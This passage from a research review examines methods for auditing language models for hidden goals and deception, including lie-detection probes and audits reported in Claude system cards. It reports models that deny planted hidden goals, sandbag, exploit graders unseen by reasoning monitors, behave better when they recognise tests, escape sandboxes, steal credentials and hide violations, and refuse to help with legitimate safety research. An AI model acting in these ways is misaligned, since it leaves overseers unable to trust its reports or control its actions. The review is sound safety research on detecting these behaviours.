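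In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model only on examples related to their secrets, and tools that examine a model's internals did unrealistically well on the secret-word model. They then added ten unrelated conversations for every relevant one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) avoids planting secrets by studying Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers detected false ones nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that needed less compute.

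### Whether a generic contrast can replace the specific one

The case for a generic contrast is that many kinds of lie may share one internal direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logical or ethical, usually work on the others, but fail on sycophantic lies and on cases where the model is expected to lie and so misleads by telling the truth. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though narrow training pairs may not find it. But the joint training included the two difficult kinds, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do on a kind left out of training.

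Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In most of these conversations, the text shows whether the model's last statement is false. In many, the model gives a true or false answer and then replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was accurate. "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and true after a true one, and the reverse holds for "No", so the probe can't succeed by learning only the word or only whether the first answer was false. This avoids the ambiguity in Jayabahu's ally-only training.

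They then tested the probes on lies that a reader can't detect from the text. Eight models had hidden goals and denied them, and the probes had to distinguish a model's denial of its own goal from its denial of a goal it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on such models. In a second test, Chinese models answered sensitive political questions, and every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Comparing these models with a reference model that had the same censorship would have shown no difference, but probes don't need a reference model.

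The tests were easier than an audit in some ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out partly true political answers, and kept a hidden-goal denial only if another monitor, which read the model's written reasoning, agreed with the label. A method that uses no probe, and instead compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, reached a similar median score on the hidden goals (0.913, against 0.908 with a probe).

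The auditor also has to list possible goals for a generic probe to check, because the model can't falsely deny a goal until it is asked about it. For one model, a probe caught 94 percent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At those rates, asking about 500 possible goals would produce about ten false alarms and would probably also flag the true goal, hostility to Marlow, if it was on the list.

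A specific question helped in another of their tests, which used agents with a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done something wrong and applied the probe to its reply. General questions about the user's wishes caused false alarms on one set of long tasks, so there they asked specifically about a hidden side task.

The case against a generic contrast is that role-play, mistakes and concealment may look different inside a model. Natarajan and colleagues grouped their probes by how similarly they scored the same answers. The 16 types of deception fell into four groups, and the probes for harmless behaviours such as role-play, jokes and ignorance formed a fifth. This suggests that deception has several internal signatures, distinct from those of harmless behaviours. The generic probe often flagged fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from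 a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, which a probe trained on overt lies judged correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

A probe can also miss a lie because of the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, the probe detected the model's denials of this goal with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users it caught 2 percent of the denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-tier role. A probe could miss the role-dependent version of the Marlow habit in the same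 way, so the auditor would again need to vary the system prompt.

Every probe for dishonesty is limited because a model can believe the false things it says. If the Marlow model learned from marketing pages that Marlow's software is unreliable, it isn't lying when it says so, and a good lie detector shouldn't flag the statement. One of the eight hidden-goal models may be a milder case. It was supposed to underperform on maths, and the probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance, which suggests that the model had not connected the question with its own behaviour.

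Researchers can't easily settle how much these cases matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with this by counting a statement as deceptive only if the model believes it is false, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading. If the Marlow model omitted Marlow whenever a user asked for a list of good accounting software, it would state nothing false, and a probe trained on falsehoods would have nothing to detect.

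## Pre-release audits of frontier models

Audits of a new model before release, like comparisons between released models, have no known answer to check against. Since September 2025, Anthropic has published such audits in the system cards (documents reporting a model's test results) of several Claude models. Anthropic keeps snapshots of each model from different points in its training, which outside auditors usually lack, but it still has to choose which snapshots to compare and which prompts to run.

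### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then ran the early and final models on the same texts, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much the average had changed.

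The auditors used eight sets of prompts. Four were honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by sabotaging research or blackmailing someone. Another set asked for the model's opinions, and another tested for sycophancy. The last two, random pre-training documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

On the honeypots, several of the ten features that grew most were for fake or fictional content. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two honeypot sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Others responded to fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent these scenarios more strongly as artificial. On one set the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the growth there could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about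 being in a test.

The ranking could find concepts that nobody had named in advance. But the researchers already knew that the model increasingly mentioned being tested as training went on, and they ran the ranking on scenarios where it often did so. None of the eight sets was about rival software firms, so a feature for hostility to Marlow would probably not have shown up.

Averaging over tokens also favours common features over rare ones. The published top-ten lists include features for word fragments and for colons after field names in structured data.

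The early snapshot also limits the result. Anthropic thinks the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent later. The ranking could show only the increase in recognition.

The researchers also amplified the difference between two models' logits, using the formula given earlier for adversarial decoding. As references, they used an earlier snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4, a previously released model. Amplification made the model mention tests more frequently, and often sooner. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to its training against sycophancy.

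### Suppressing the features for fake content

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in ordinary use. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from fourteen directions that they associated with recognising tests. Ten were autoencoder features, including four from the ranking. The remaining four directions were differences between activations on paired texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

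| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, steering away from any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less. Steering away from ten random features had a smaller effect and never produced a misaligned action, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, but considers this less likely because the paired texts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

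In a separate set of 50 automated audit scenarios, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the clearest effects, increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data out, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In another, it normally declined to manage a mine because the situation looked like a test, but with the feature suppressed it kept production going after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own.

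Anthropic then asked whether the features also predict the model's behaviour without steering. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 synthetic honeypots. They used an earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned the test so often that too few other answers remained. The features modestly distinguished answers that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among the answers that didn't, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The predictions were weaker still with activations from the prompts alone.

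Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation between answers, but their effect on behaviour could still be large. All 1,000 samples came from honeypots, so a feature that was strongly active in every sample could reduce misbehaviour throughout and still predict almost nothing about which answers were worse. Detecting such an effect would require a contrast between honeypots and equally tempting situations that the model takes to be real, and nobody has an easy way to build the second group.

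Anthropic also reports that, even with these features suppressed, the final model was no more misaligned than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 percent of the synthetic honeypots and over 40 percent of the research sabotage prompts. With 100 honeypot prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between 8.5 and 11 percent is about 4 points, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 exceeded Sonnet 4's rate under some kinds of steering. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the synthetic honeypots, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

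### Diffing in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the comparison between snapshots for its next two Opus models, with different prompts.

| Model | What Anthropic compared | Prompts | A limit that Anthropic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | An early post-training snapshot and the final model | Four honeypot sets, two other tests and two controls | Finding no deception features doesn't rule out deception |
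| Opus 4.5 | Several post-training snapshots | Honeypots and tests of deception and sycophancy | The significance of some trends is unclear |
| Opus 4.6 | Several post-training snapshots | Training environments and alignment tests | Its separate checks could miss subtle, unstated sandbagging |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes "unsupervised model diffing", in which researchers read through the ten features that had grown most on each test. A feature for storytelling prose ranked second on the tests of blackmail and of framing someone for a crime. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated these scenarios as fiction or role-play. On a test of whether the model would help to deceive users, two of the top three features concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. The model may have learned to refuse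 these requests by treating them like prompt injections.

The choice of text may explain an apparent conflict in the Opus 4.5 results. The model mentioned being tested increasingly often during training and ended at about the same level as Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had not trained it on honeypots. But the researchers also tracked a hand-picked set of features on a subset of training transcripts, and the features for recognising tests did not increase substantially. Ordinary training tasks may give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test than a honeypot does.

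The same monitoring found a feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" and grew substantially early in post-training. It fired on formatting tokens and on parts of the phrase in which Claude introduces itself as Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic lists this as an interesting observation but does not explain it. An auditor worried about excessive loyalty to a developer would want to investigate the feature, but would miss its growth if her earliest snapshot came after that stage of training.

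The steering experiments were also less conclusive for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random features increased misaligned behaviour too, though by less than suppressing the features for recognising tests. Anthropic concludes that some of the effect came from pushing the model into unusual internal states, the same problem Grant and colleagues identified in patching.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no particularly concerning patterns when comparing snapshots. Features for factual accuracy and uncertainty grew on honesty tests, and features for AIs in science fiction declined on the honeypots. Anthropic contrasts this with Sonnet 4.5, where the same analysis had found dramatic growth in recognition of tests.

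Yet a different method suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests very often. The researchers took activations from 50 random tokens of each answer to the blackmail test and gave them to an activation oracle. The oracle's descriptions very often mentioned awareness of being tested, even when the answer did not. Suppressing the most effective direction substantially lowered the rate of such mentions, but it stayed fairly high.

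Both results can be correct. If the model already recognised the blackmail scenario as a test at the early snapshot, its recognition would be high throughout, and a ranking by growth would not include that scenario. The blackmail scenario is one of Anthropic's less realistic tests. The oracle's figure may also be too high, because the researchers counted an answer if any of its 50 tokens gave a positive reading. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 percent of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, of answers from a model that did not suspect a test.

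A check for sandbagging on Opus 4.6 has a similar gap. Anthropic compared training snapshots on about 200 dangerous-capability tasks and found eight on which a later snapshot scored clearly lower than an earlier one. Three of these were biological or chemical weapons tasks that later snapshots refused to answer, while a version of the model without harmlessness training did not refuse and scored highly. Anthropic found harmless explanations for most of the others and judged the rest not concerning, though it does not fully understand two of them. It notes that this check would reveal sandbagging only if the tendency developed partway through training. A model that underperformed from the first snapshot onwards would show no drop.

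### Monitoring chosen concepts

Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *Section 4b* of a third party's summary of the card, an automated pipeline picked out features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and recognition of tests, then monitored them by periodically sampling transcripts during post-training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that the researchers used gradients to find which features influenced the model's behaviour. Anthropic also used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for a preset list of concepts when it audited Claude Opus 4.7.

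This kind of monitoring can detect a tendency present from the first snapshot, since it measures how active a feature is and not only how much that activity has grown. However, the list of concepts has to include the tendency. A feature for deception might fire when the Marlow model denies its bias, but a feature for the bias itself would be on the list only if someone had thought to include it.

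The method was useful when researchers already had bad behaviour to examine. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview escaped from sandboxes (restricted test environments), stole credentials and covered up rule violations, according to the summary's *Overview*. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these incidents. According to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*, the most severe incidents came before the last changes to training, and in about 29 percent of audit transcripts the final model privately considered that it might be in a test.

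### "No worse than the previous model"

Anthropic often supports its conclusions about a new model by comparing it with earlier ones. For Opus 4.5, it did not write a full case that the model was safe from misalignment. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and had since added safeguards. A preliminary audit also found less misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in Opus 4 or any other recent frontier model. Anthropic therefore strongly believed that it could make at least as strong an argument for Opus 4.5. The comparison has some basis because the Opus 4 report was an assessment in its own right, but any mistake in that report carries over to the conclusion about Opus 4.5.

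Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to find what has got worse. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic measured how often an attacker with 200 attempts could hijack the model while it operated a computer. With safeguards on, the attacker succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent against Opus 4.7.

The conclusion can depend on which earlier model Anthropic uses for comparison. When the researchers suppressed one direction associated with recognising tests in Opus 4.6, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 (its direct predecessor) and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed below that of the slightly older Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would behave worse than Opus 4.5 in ordinary use, since the researchers steered only Opus 4.6. Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5 is also fairly cautious, because it compared a steered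 new model with older models that could still recognise the tests.

Without steering, a new model can look safer just because it recognises more tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 percent of tempting situations they believe are real and never misbehave when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 30 percent of the tests and the new one 80 percent, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 7 percent and 2 percent. The new model looks more than three times as safe, although both would behave the same in ordinary use.

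A lower rate of misbehaviour may also not mean lower risk if the new model is more capable. *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases, down from 25 percent two generations earlier, a roughly 31-fold drop. Anthropic nonetheless argues that the model's rare failures could do more damage. Total harm could rise if each failure were more than 31 times as damaging, or if users gave the model far more to do.

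Even a fair comparison between equally capable models leaves out the dispositions they share. Reporting each model's behaviour separately avoids this, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its tests of Opus 4.5. The Institute spent eight days testing an early snapshot, with Sonnet 4.5 for comparison. It found no sabotage of safety research by either model, but both frequently refused to help with safety research they described as inappropriate or concerning, including work on reducing models' autonomy. A list of differences between the two models might have omitted these refusals. The Institute cautioned that it had tested a limited set of scenarios and that the models' recognition of tests complicated the results.

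The same argument appears in newer system cards. Anthropic's summary of the alignment results for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It also compares the model favourably with other developers' models, a comparison that can help reveal habits that only Claude models share. Some findings in the summary don't depend on comparison with another model. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and its internal activations indicate that it recognises them as transgressive.

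### A critique of the Opus 4.8 card

A published critique of the Opus 4.8 system card objects to several conclusions that rest on comparisons. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The critic replies that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 is no better on any relevant measure, and it did better on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, whose results Anthropic discounted.

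The critic also doubts that reading a model's written reasoning is enough to monitor it. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When researchers decoded its activations into words, they found signs that it was thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of the episodes they sampled, and signs that it was exploiting this in about 0.5 percent. If the decoding is right, an auditor whose only output measure was the written reasoning would miss most of these cases. The critic points out that the decoding could be picking up something else, in which case auditors can't rely on it to find what the written reasoning leaves out.

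In the steering experiments, suppressing directions associated with recognising tests moderately increased unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse. But suppressing a control direction with no relevant meaning reduced the model's remarks about tests roughly as much as suppressing some of the meaningful directions did. So a drop in those remarks doesn't show that the model had stopped recognising tests.

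The objection most relevant to shared dispositions is that some of the judging was done by a model from the same family. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored some of its tests, and a version of Opus 4.7 was one of the two models that ran the automated audits. Models from one family may have the same faults and overlook them in each other. If both had learned to treat Marlow's software as unreliable, Opus 4.7 might classify a hostile answer as a fair summary of the facts. Anthropic acknowledged that its judge's biases could affect the scores, and tested whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. The critic answers that this test detects favouritism towards a name but misses reasoning errors that two models share.

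The critic doesn't identify a behaviour that the judges missed, accepts that outside testing by the AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs reduces the problem, and says that none of the objections shows Opus 4.8 to be unsafe. But the critique gives a good reason to use judges from other developers for at least part of an audit.

### Comparisons within one model

Some of Anthropic's tests compare the same model's responses to two prompts, so they need no earlier model. For Opus 4.5, the researchers checked whether Claude favours itself when choosing the best AI model from a set of benchmark scores. They compared its choices when the models had their real names with its choices when they had code names. Opus 4.5 was less inclined to favour itself than other recent Claude models, and in this test it was biased against itself. This design would reveal self-promotion even if every Claude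 model did it. The Marlow auditor could use it by replacing the names of software firms with invented ones.

Anthropic tested whether its models agreed more with a government's position when asked in the local language than when asked in English. Both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed a significant tendency to do so. When asked in the local language whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said yes and didn't mention any dispute. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to answer more consistently across languages, both described the dispute, though the gap between languages was slightly larger in Opus 4.6.

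Anthropic's alignment assessment of Sonnet 4.5 would probably not have revealed this habit. Anthropic notes in the assessment's closing list of open questions that its evaluations did not include conversations in languages other than English.
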